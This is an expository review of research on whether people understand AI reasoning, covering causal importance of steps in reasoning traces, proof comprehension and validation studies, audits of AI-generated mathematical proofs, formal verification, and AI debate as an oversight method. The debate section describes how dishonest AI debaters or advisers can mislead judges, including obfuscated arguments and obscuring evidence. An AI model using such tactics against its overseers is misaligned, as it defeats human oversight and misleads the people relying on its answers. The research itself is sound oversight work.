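People who read a trace can't reliably tell which earlier sentence the model's next one depended on, even with a clue that often echoed the missing sentence. Their agreement with each other doesn't mean that they are right. Readers got 38% right on R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's, so the average could have been quite different with another pair of models.

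### Steps that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's importance by its effect on the final answer. They regenerated the rest of a trace 100 times from each sentence, and compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. They used 20 traces from a single model, on problems it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

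Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The trace initially points to 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because leading zeros don't count and the first 6 therefore needs only three. The thirteenth sentence starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the right answer rises sharply. The conversion takes many more sentences, but the model's approach is mostly settled by then.

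This makes the odd answers in Levy and colleagues' test less surprising, since an announcement such as "let me break this down" is a kind of plan. It also suggests that a judge who carefully checks the calculations may find errors but still misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because the sentence that determined the outcome may contain nothing to check.

Can anyone pick out the influential steps just by reading? Lim and colleagues' participants agreed only modestly on which step mattered most, and without measurements nobody could say who was right. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had the measurements, though they tested AI judges and not people. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

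A = Q − V

V is the share of fresh continuations started just before a step that end in the same answer as the original trace. Q is the same share for continuations started just after the step, and A is Q minus V. In one geometry problem, two sentences that look much alike have different values of A. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and A is zero. Later, it writes that it may have placed a point wrongly, and the share rises from 52% to 94%, so A is 0.42.

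Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the share by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. Fewer than one step in 50 qualified. Untrained AI judges found these steps slightly more often than chance, but the best judge scored a ninth to a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges that the researchers trained on measured examples did much better on traces with wrong answers, where 55% to 60% of their top-ranked steps were consequential on problems from the same sources as their training. On traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% of their top-ranked steps were consequential.

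Du and colleagues suggest that wrong traces may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, so a judge can find it without understanding the rest. In a correct trace, the consequential step is more likely to be a real discovery, and the text seems to give much less indication of where it is. The experiment makes it less likely that Levy and colleagues' readers failed simply because they were human, though it doesn't show how people would do.

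Du and colleagues point out that advantage also differs from logical necessity. Suppose a strong model averages the two classes' marks correctly however it begins. Every step in its trace then has an advantage of zero, including the sum that gives 75, because the model would have reached the right answer anyway. A reader would still be right to call that sum essential to the argument, even though it made no difference to the model's behaviour.

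The model may still have had a use for such a step, though. Du and colleagues found that when a small model reasoned at length, the right answer was already the likely outcome at the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when it didn't. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each fresh continuation used to measure this contained new reasoning, so the figure shows that the outcome was predictable, not that the model could have reached it without writing anything.

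### A fairer test of readers

A better version of the reader study would use problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, because a step can make much difference to the answer only on those. For each step, researchers would generate many continuations with and without its content, and discard those in which the removed content reappeared, as Macar and colleagues did. They would then compare the final answers as well as the next sentence. To find out whether the model used a particular fact, they would have to change it in both the problem and the trace.

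The readers' task would be closer to ranking the steps than to picking the one true cause. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that could supply part of the answer key. It scores each pair of steps by how much the probability of the later step depends on the earlier one. By default, the method leaves out one step at a time, which the paper lists as a limitation, so restored content could distort these scores too.

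The test should ask separately which steps the conclusion logically needs. Someone who answers that well but can't rank the steps by influence understands the argument but not the model's process. Levy and colleagues' test would have marked that person wrong. One group of readers could also practise first on examples where the steps' influence has been measured. With such training, Du and colleagues' AI judges improved several-fold on wrong answers but far less on right ones, and this group would show whether people follow the same pattern.

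## Do people who accept a proof understand it?

Mathematics educators have already worked out what a test of proof comprehension should cover, whereas experimenters have to invent their own test for most reasoning traces. Educators have also watched students and mathematicians judge human-written proofs, and their results give a baseline for the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

An ancient argument shows that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide evenly:

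1. Take any finite list of primes.
2. Multiply them all together and add 1. Call the result N.
3. N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides it.
4. If q were on the list, it would divide both N and the product, and so also their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1.
5. So q is missing from the list, and no finite list contains every prime.

Someone can correctly judge this proof valid because they remember it from school, because each line looks reasonable, or because they see why adding 1 makes it work.

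### What there is to understand in a proof

Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out what a student who understands a proof should be able to show. They built on a model for school geometry, which covered what the statements mean, what logical status each one has and how they chain together. To this they added the proof's main ideas, its components, its method and its relation to examples. van Bommel (2018), in *Mathematical Proofs 101*, lists the seven resulting facets, which would give questions like these for the proof about primes:

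| Facet | Sample question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does "q divides N" mean? | N is a whole-number multiple of q. |
| Justification of claims | Why can't q divide both N and the product? | It would also divide their difference, which is 1. |
| Logical structure | Does the proof claim that q is on the list? | No. Step 4 supposes so only to show that it is impossible. |
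| Higher-level ideas | What is the main idea, in one sentence? | From any finite list of primes, you can build a number whose prime factors are all missing from the list. |
| General method | How could you show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4? | Multiply any list of such primes together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result must have a prime factor of the same kind, which can't be on the list. |
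| Application to examples | What happens with the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13? | N is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list. |
| Modular structure | What are the proof's parts, and what does each one do? | Steps 1 to 3 produce q, step 4 shows that q is new, and step 5 draws the conclusion. |

The question about the list up to 13 can reveal whether a reader wrongly thinks N itself must be prime. For that list N is 30,031, which isn't prime, and the proof doesn't require it to be. The mistake is easy to make because shorter lists can give primes, as in 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. A reader with this false belief could still answer questions about step 4 correctly.

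Mejía-Ramos and colleagues recognised that students may answer some questions just by matching symbols. As one remedy, they suggest giving students a poor choice for the number the proof depends on and asking why the proof would then fail. For instance, if someone added 2 to the product instead of 1, the list 2, 3 would give 8, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list.

The mathematicians they consulted also mentioned two kinds of understanding that earlier research on proofs had not discussed. One is recognising where a proof stops being routine, which here is step 2. The other is knowing why the obvious approach to a theorem fails. An obvious approach here would be to look for a formula that turns each prime into a larger one, but no simple formula does this.

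Some researchers doubt that these are separate abilities. Davies (2020) had judges compare students' written summaries of a proof, and argues that comprehension has only one dimension in early undergraduate mathematics. If so, students who do well on one kind of question will generally do well on the others, and a short test would be enough to measure comprehension. This might not hold for a specialist reading a hundred-page proof, who can check every line of one chapter without knowing how it fits with the rest.

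A proof's layout can also improve some aspects of understanding at the expense of others. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) describe a common complaint that proofs written line by line hide the overall method. A "structured proof" puts the main ideas first and moves the details to lower levels. According to van Bommel, an early version of their study found that students who read structured proofs could discuss the key ideas better but did slightly worse on other aspects of comprehension. This may be because the layout separates claims from the evidence for them.

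Teachers and researchers rarely assess whether students understand the proofs they are shown, according to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants. Most research has instead studied validation, in which readers decide whether an argument is a valid proof.

Validation and comprehension are different tasks. Someone reading for comprehension usually assumes the proof is right because of who wrote it or where it appeared. A student could therefore do well on all seven kinds of question without ever asking whether a step might be false. Someone reading for validation has to ask this, but can reach the right verdict without grasping the main idea.

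### How well students judge proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates, all training in mathematics or in teaching it, whether each of four student-written arguments proved a theorem. According to Weber (2008), the theorem was that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Without help, the undergraduates did no better than chance. They concentrated on surface features such as algebraic notation and calculations, and Selden and Selden suspected that neither the undergraduates nor their instructors realised how limited the undergraduates' ability to check proofs was.

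Eight people judging four arguments is a very small sample, but other studies had similar results. In two of them, schoolteachers often accepted invalid arguments as proofs. In 2010, Weber tested successful undergraduates. Few made the mistake that teachers usually worry about, which is thinking that examples can prove a general claim, but many accepted invalid arguments that had the form of a deduction.

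Healy and Hoyles found that school students expected their teacher to give algebraic arguments the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. This resembles the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on readers of psychological explanations, though the students were predicting what their teacher would prefer, not stating their own preferences.

Van Bommel describes a classroom exercise that roughly measures how often students approve flawed proofs. Zerr and Zerr had students review one another's proofs in 105 rounds. Of the 52 first drafts with mistakes, reviewers judged 38% to be correct and fully dealt with the problems in only 35%. The other 53 drafts were correct, and a reviewer's suggestion would have made the proof wrong in only two cases. Zerr and Zerr suggest that students mostly see correct proofs and have little practice in criticising them.

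*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 18 first-year students with 12 research mathematicians from the same university. Everyone judged six short purported proofs while a camera tracked their eyes. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. According to van Bommel, the mathematicians reliably rejected these three, whereas the students did so only about half the time.

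The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55% of it on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae, and the mathematicians spent more time on the words between them, which contain most of the logic.

The mathematicians' eyes also moved back and forth more often between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock take this as a sign that they were working out the unstated reason, or warrant, that leads from one line to the next. In the proof about primes, step 3 relies on the unstated fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A reader has to notice that a reason is missing, supply it and check that it is true. However, Inglis and Alcock point out that eye movements can't show whether anyone understood what they looked at.

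Readers may understand a proof better if they explain each line to themselves as they read. Students trained to do this scored higher on a comprehension test.

### Mathematicians disagree too

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians agree almost completely about whether a proof is valid, and several philosophers have made the same claim. Weber's 2008 study tested this by giving Selden and Selden's four arguments to eight mathematicians. They were unanimous on only two of the arguments. One mathematician dissented on one of the others, and two dissented on the other.

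Inglis and Alcock found a larger split. Of their twelve mathematicians, six called a short argument about the number e and logarithms valid and six called it invalid, so two picked at random would disagree about 55% of the time. The group also disagreed about two of the arguments from Selden and Selden's set.

Several of those who rejected an argument gave their reasons aloud. One mathematician wasn't sure which definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm the argument about e relied on, since either function can be defined from the other. She expected the argument to work anyway. Another called it "probably valid" but thought it left too many assumptions unstated. Both seem to have followed the argument well enough, but they objected to how much it left to the reader.

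Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation would resolve the disagreement. Or they may have different standards for how much a proof must spell out. For this argument, the participants' comments fit the second explanation better, but only some of them explained their verdicts, and all twelve worked in one department.

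Students often judge invalid arguments to be valid, so their acceptance of a proof is weak evidence that they understand it. Mathematicians' verdicts are also weaker evidence of understanding than one might expect, because mathematicians with a similar understanding of a proof can disagree about whether it is valid.

Experts can also accept a step without finding the author's reason for it. When the mathematicians Weber studied couldn't see why a line followed, they sometimes tried a few examples or made an informal argument of their own. This is usually sensible, but they are then judging the claim more than the text. An expert who silently adds "because the classes are equal" to the class-average trace is also supplying their own reason for a step.

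Mathematicians' own accounts of how they read are not fully reliable either. Some of Weber's participants said they first skim a proof to get the big picture, then return to the details. In the eye-tracking study, mathematicians on average did not look at the last line of a proof until half their reading time had passed, which is too late for an initial skim. But the proofs were short, and the people who described skimming may have been thinking of longer ones or of reading to learn.

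### What the reviewers of OpenAI's proofs checked

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI says that an internal model produced the arguments, that people wrote them up with a model's help, and that the model then rewrote the results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviewer reports that together cover all ten chapters. The reports leave no main result with a confirmed substantive error. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the reviewers did not reconstruct all ten proofs, and that the 18 reports may not come from 18 independent reviewers. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one report each.

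What the reviewers worked out for themselves varied a great deal:

- For Chapter 1, which is about limits on how densely spheres can fill space, a reviewer independently calculated the central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044. The reviewer accepted many of the estimates behind the result without deriving them again.
- In Chapter 2, the numerical and structural claims held up, but the reports leave parts that depend on representation theory and compactness arguments for other specialists to check.
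- The Chapter 7 reviewers found that the reconstruction and the handling of exponents made sense, though the text abbreviates some of the calculations.
- In Chapter 10, the text calls one optimisation "direct" without showing the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as an omission in the writing unless someone finds that the calculation fails.

Chapter 8 caused the most difficulty. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. The disagreement resembles the split over the argument about e, but here the missing material was at the edge of what specialists know. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete.

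An early audit of Chapter 6, to which Sienicki and Sienicki themselves contributed, mistakenly reported that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The condition concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditors, though they read carefully, took it for the probability of success. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

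The audit has its own weaknesses. Its authors acknowledge that they took part in the reviews they assess, and they used generative AI to help write and check the article. They sort the reports into reviews that people wrote alone, reviews written with AI assistance, and AI analyses that a person checked and adopted. When the archive doesn't record which kind a report is, they leave it unclassified, so readers can't tell how much of the understanding in it was a person's.

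### Using a proof as evidence of understanding it

Later research by other mathematicians gives some better evidence of comprehension. Chapter 3 constructs a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetries) that is "non-sofic", meaning roughly that finite arrangements can't approximate it. Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to produce a different source of examples. Kun and Thom examined how the construction works and derived further examples from it. This is close to answering the comprehension model's "general method" question with a new theorem, which someone who had only approved the proof couldn't easily have done.

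Other follow-up work is better evidence that the results are true than that anyone understood their proofs. Song proved stronger results than those in Chapter 7, which shows that certain approximation problems are hard for computers. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's main conclusion, whether or not anyone followed OpenAI's argument. Zhou, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, independently found a counterexample to the conjecture that Chapter 4 refutes. Zhou's counterexample is a single pair of mathematical objects, while OpenAI claims an infinite family. If someone later found a flaw in OpenAI's proof, the conjecture would still be refuted, but Zhou's work would not support the claim about the infinite family.

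So a few specialists probably understood at least one of the ten arguments well. For most of the chapters, the public evidence consists of favourable reports with stated gaps.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

AI proofs might be harder to understand than human proofs, even when both are correct. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved each proposition three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved each one once. For each proposition, the models could use Euclid's definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions but couldn't see his proof. The human proofs came from Heath's English translation.

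The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number of items both cite by the number at least one cites. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored about 0.68 on average, while an Opus proof and the human one scored about 0.37. Roughly 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for Astra, compared with 314 for Heath's text.

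For one proposition about ratios, the human proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The model argues directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs cite nothing in common. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". They told Astra to prefer established theorems, but this made almost no difference.

The researchers also measured how far back the proofs' citations go. With the propositions numbered in order, Opus proofs cite material an average of 111.2 places earlier, compared with 86.3 for human proofs. These averages include basic assumptions, which all count as being at the very beginning, but the models' citations still went further back when the researchers counted only propositions.

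Part of the difference probably comes from how the models and Heath's text cite earlier results. The researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Heath's text leaves many obvious assumptions unstated. An AI judge found that about 68% of the final Opus proofs used the same line of argument as the human proof but gave citations at a different level of detail. Distance is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Every reader of the last books of the *Elements* knows a basic theorem about congruent triangles, even though it appears hundreds of places earlier.

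Li and colleagues expect proofs in this style to be less readable. Long chains of small steps could plausibly make the higher-level ideas harder to see. But stating the warrants might help a student explain why each line follows, which Selden and Selden's undergraduates had trouble doing. The two effects could cancel out in an overall rating and appear only in answers to separate comprehension questions.

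In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured redundancy in formal proofs, which a program checks. He compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger than they would be without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. In the proof about primes, a needless intermediate claim might be that N is odd whenever 2 is on the list. This is true, but the rest of the proof doesn't use it, and a reader would waste time wondering what it was for.

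Aryal also estimated how much length each proof could save by proving every repeated piece once and then reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of this possible saving, and mathlib's 73%. Some of the gap comes from automated tools that write parts of a formal proof. Among proofs that didn't use them, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib is a demanding standard because people build it as a shared library for reuse, and few mathematicians would read either kind of proof line by line. Still, the needless claims are a sign that the models did not tidy up their arguments as someone writing for a reader would.

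The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes a similar complaint about AI proofs written in ordinary language. Their spelling and grammar are nearly perfect, he writes, but they often explain trivial points at length and the most interesting part of the argument too briefly. They also tend to omit the overview that would let a reader decide whether the proof is worth their time.

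Tao thinks polish can itself be a problem. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. A model can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so the text is "easy to read and hard to learn from". If he is right, AI proofs hide the point where a proof stops being routine, which the mathematicians consulted by Mejía-Ramos and colleagues wanted readers to recognise. Such proofs may also, like a smooth lecture, seem easier to understand than they are.

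None of this work tested how well readers understood AI proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki compiled reviewers' assessments, Li and colleagues and Aryal measured the proofs themselves, and Tao gave an expert's impressions. Researchers could design an experiment without much difficulty. They could take theorems that have both a human and an AI proof, give each reader one version at random, and ask the seven kinds of question about it. If they also planted errors in some copies, they could find out whether readers who understood a proof better were more likely to reject the faulty versions.

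### Can a program's check replace a reader's understanding?

A program can now settle some questions about a proof without any reader following it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the records for OpenAI's ten main results list no unproved gaps.

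In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that such a check shows that the formal statement follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to express that there are infinitely many primes by stating that for every prime p there is a prime q with q > p. If they write q ≥ p by mistake, the theorem has a one-line proof, because q can be p. The kernel will accept that proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes.

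The case for relying on such checks starts from a common view of ordinary proofs, which Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call the Standard View and argue against in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. On this view, a proof in a journal justifies its theorem because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. The philosopher Jody Azzouni adds that this explains why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct. If a formal proof provides the justification, then having one is at least as good as having an expert's opinion that one exists.

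The evidence about human readers strengthens this case. Undergraduates judge simple arguments about as accurately as they would by guessing, mathematicians can split evenly over whether a short argument is valid, and reviewers of OpenAI's work objected to a formula that a PDF reader had garbled. Tao points out that the correctness of a formally verified proof does not depend on its author's reputation or diligence. Mathematicians already accept some results without understanding the proofs, since they rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read.

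But somebody has usually read those proofs, and critics of the Standard View think this matters. The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while looking for proofs, and with an oracle they would stop looking. A model that produces correct proofs nobody can follow would be a little like this oracle, though people could still study its proofs.

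Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. Mathematicians want more from a proof than assurance that the theorem is true, and some failed proofs have taught them a great deal. They also think the Standard View gets the order of explanation wrong. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so being formalisable can't be what made those arguments convincing.

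This last point is a good reply to the claim that all justification comes from formal proofs, but a much weaker reason to doubt a machine-checked theorem. People designed thermometers to agree with their sense of hot and cold, but now trust the thermometer when the two differ.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender of the Standard View, says that explaining how proofs justify theorems is compatible with valuing proofs for other reasons. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that many of the view's supporters would agree that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. In practice, the two sides disagree about when a result is finished. A checked theorem with the right statement is enough for an engineer who needs to know that a code will correct errors, but without the idea behind it, the theorem may be of little use to a mathematician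 who wants to prove the next one.

Even the engineer has to understand the formal statement and its definitions well enough to confirm that they mean what they should. In the comprehension model, the checker takes over justifying each claim, but people still need to understand what the terms and statements mean. That can be much easier than following the proof, but it can also be hard when the definitions are unfamiliar and an AI model wrote them.

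Tao proposes a stricter standard, that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also thinks that a proof is incomplete, even after formal verification, if no human can properly explain it. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them. Formal verification could show that these proofs are correct, but by Tao's standard they would remain incomplete until someone could explain them.

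## Do judges of AI debates understand the arguments they side with?

A proof assistant can check an argument only when someone has written it in a formal language, which is rarely possible for questions about medicine, history or law. For such questions, some AI safety researchers propose debate, in which two AI systems try to expose each other's mistakes before a judge who knows less than either. Experiments with human judges mostly measure how often the judges pick the true answer. A judge could pick the true answer without understanding the argument for it, and the theory behind debate relies on judges being able to do so.

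### How a debate works

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a judge gets a question about a science-fiction story they haven't read, with one right answer and one wrong one. Two debaters who have the story each defend one answer, in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations, which the software marks as genuine. After each round the judge says how likely each answer is, comments or asks questions, and decides whether to continue. A round reveals less than 2% of the story on average.

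The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Before the penalty for length, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1 and one who reaches 80% scores −0.32. A judge at 80% therefore gains from another round only if it takes them to about 83% or higher. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from making the debaters read out the whole story.

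To find out what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn, so the judge reads as much in each round as in a debate. They intend consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where people rate the output of one model that may know more than they do.

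### Checking only the disputed step

In the debate protocol that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge has to assess only one part of the argument to settle the whole debate, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

Suppose the two classes in the earlier example have 20 and 30 pupils, and one debater says the overall average is 76 while the other says 75. The first debater argues that the classes scored 1,400 and 2,400 marks, or 3,800 for 50 pupils. The opponent then has to say which part is wrong. If it disputes the 2,400, the judge only has to multiply 30 by 80 to see that the first debater is right.

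The judge has little to check even when the argument is long. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the opponent must say in each round which half contains the mistake, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. The judge checks that step and accepts the other 1,023 because an opponent who wanted to win chose not to dispute them.

That is a sensible reason to accept a step, but it concerns the opponent's incentives, not the step itself. A judge who has multiplied 30 by 80 and ruled for 76 may have no idea why the class sizes matter. When debate works as its inventors hoped, people can reach well-founded verdicts on arguments they don't understand. This helps anyone who wants to check a system that reasons beyond human ability, but it also means the verdict is poor evidence that the judge understood the argument.

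### Arguments too long to refute

The theory assumes, in Michael and colleagues' words, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This may not hold in what researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A debater offers a very long argument for a false conclusion. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but it can't tell which one. The debater who made the argument may not know either.

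If the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, an opponent that challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong one. If it picks any other step, the judge correctly finds no error in that step and rules for the false conclusion. More careful reading wouldn't have helped.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions two theoretical replies, both by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Their 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, is for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power and a judge who can compute much less than either. The debaters' limits matter because an honest debater that needed unlimited computation to win would be useless in practice.

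Their 2025 protocol, prover–estimator debate, addresses long arguments more directly. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim to cast doubt on the conclusion. For example, if it gave each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right would be only 37%.

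These are mathematical proposals, and a person must still judge the small claims that remain at the end. Carro and colleagues also cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

Experiments with human judges have used much shorter arguments, so they can't show whether the replies succeed. The judges also weighed whole transcripts, so understanding should matter more than in the original theory, where the dispute narrows to one step.

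### Debates about stories the judges hadn't read

In two early studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn of argument in one study and two in the other. Carro and colleagues report that these short debates did not make the human judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they must have learned nearly everything they knew from the transcript.

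Michael and colleagues then examined the wrong verdicts. In 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge who follows both sides can still go wrong if the decisive quotation never appears, so many of these judges may have understood everything they were shown. In 33% of the errors in debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

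When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their instructions did not bring out the skill it had.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later, on questions from the same collection. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the software kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Across 953 judgements, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

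Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, partly based on how well they explained their verdicts. This is a sensible way to choose judges without an answer key, but less articulate judges might not reach 88% accuracy.

Judges who could question the debaters between rounds and judges who only read a finished transcript were equally accurate, which makes it doubtful that the arguments themselves led judges to the truth. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps the judges already understood what they needed to, or didn't know what to ask.

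Khan and colleagues also varied what AI judges saw. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and quotations, and best with quotations alone. The arguments seem to have helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the judge. If human judges are similar, they may often have been right because an honest debater picked a revealing quotation, whether or not they followed the argument around it. Researchers could easily repeat the comparison with human judges.

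Khan and colleagues could have answered part of the question from the explanations that judges wrote. They read the explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts to analyze the errors. In debates, the most common cause was again that the debater with the correct answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Analyzing the correct verdicts in the same way would have shown how many judges were right for a good reason.

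### Debates about contested claims

People already have opinions about masks and vaccines, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Someone who believes in masks might reject it because it sounds like a criticism of masks.

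OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 debate sessions and the single adviser in 448 consultancy sessions, with scientific sources to cite. Judges gave a verdict, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then gave a second verdict. Between the two verdicts, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Many of the mainstream judges' errors came from giving up a correct answer, which they did about 60% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them.

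The breakdown by adviser lets us separate judges' ability to tell right advice from wrong (discrimination) from their readiness to approve it. Across all consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 183 of the 218 sessions where it was right (84%) and in 144 of the 230 where it was wrong (63%). That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.67 and a response bias (c) of about −0.66, a strong lean towards approval. With the same discrimination and a neutral threshold, judges would have been about 63% accurate. On these figures, excessive agreement accounts for only about three of the ten points by which debate beat consultancy. The rest presumably reflects what judges learned from hearing the other side.

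Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than no opinion after a debate, and was misleading after a consultancy. Judges who said they were more than 80% sure were the most overconfident.

Judges wrote a justification for each final verdict, but Rahman and colleagues' main results concern the verdicts and confidence ratings. If a mainstream judge came to accept the claim about cloth masks, those results would show the same improvement whether the judge had learned how the two fabrics filter particles or had merely noticed that only one debater cited a journal.

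### Can judges use what they learned on another question?

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) came closest to testing comprehension. They chose ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

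Some participants answered the same question both times, while others got a new question afterwards on the same general topic. For example, one debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that a ban held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up. The later question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft to be unworkable.

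| | One adviser, same question | Debate, same question | Debate, related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) | 45 (50.6%) |
| Right after | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) | 52 (58.4%) |
| Right before, wrong after | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Wrong before, right after | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 | 53 → 57 |

The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

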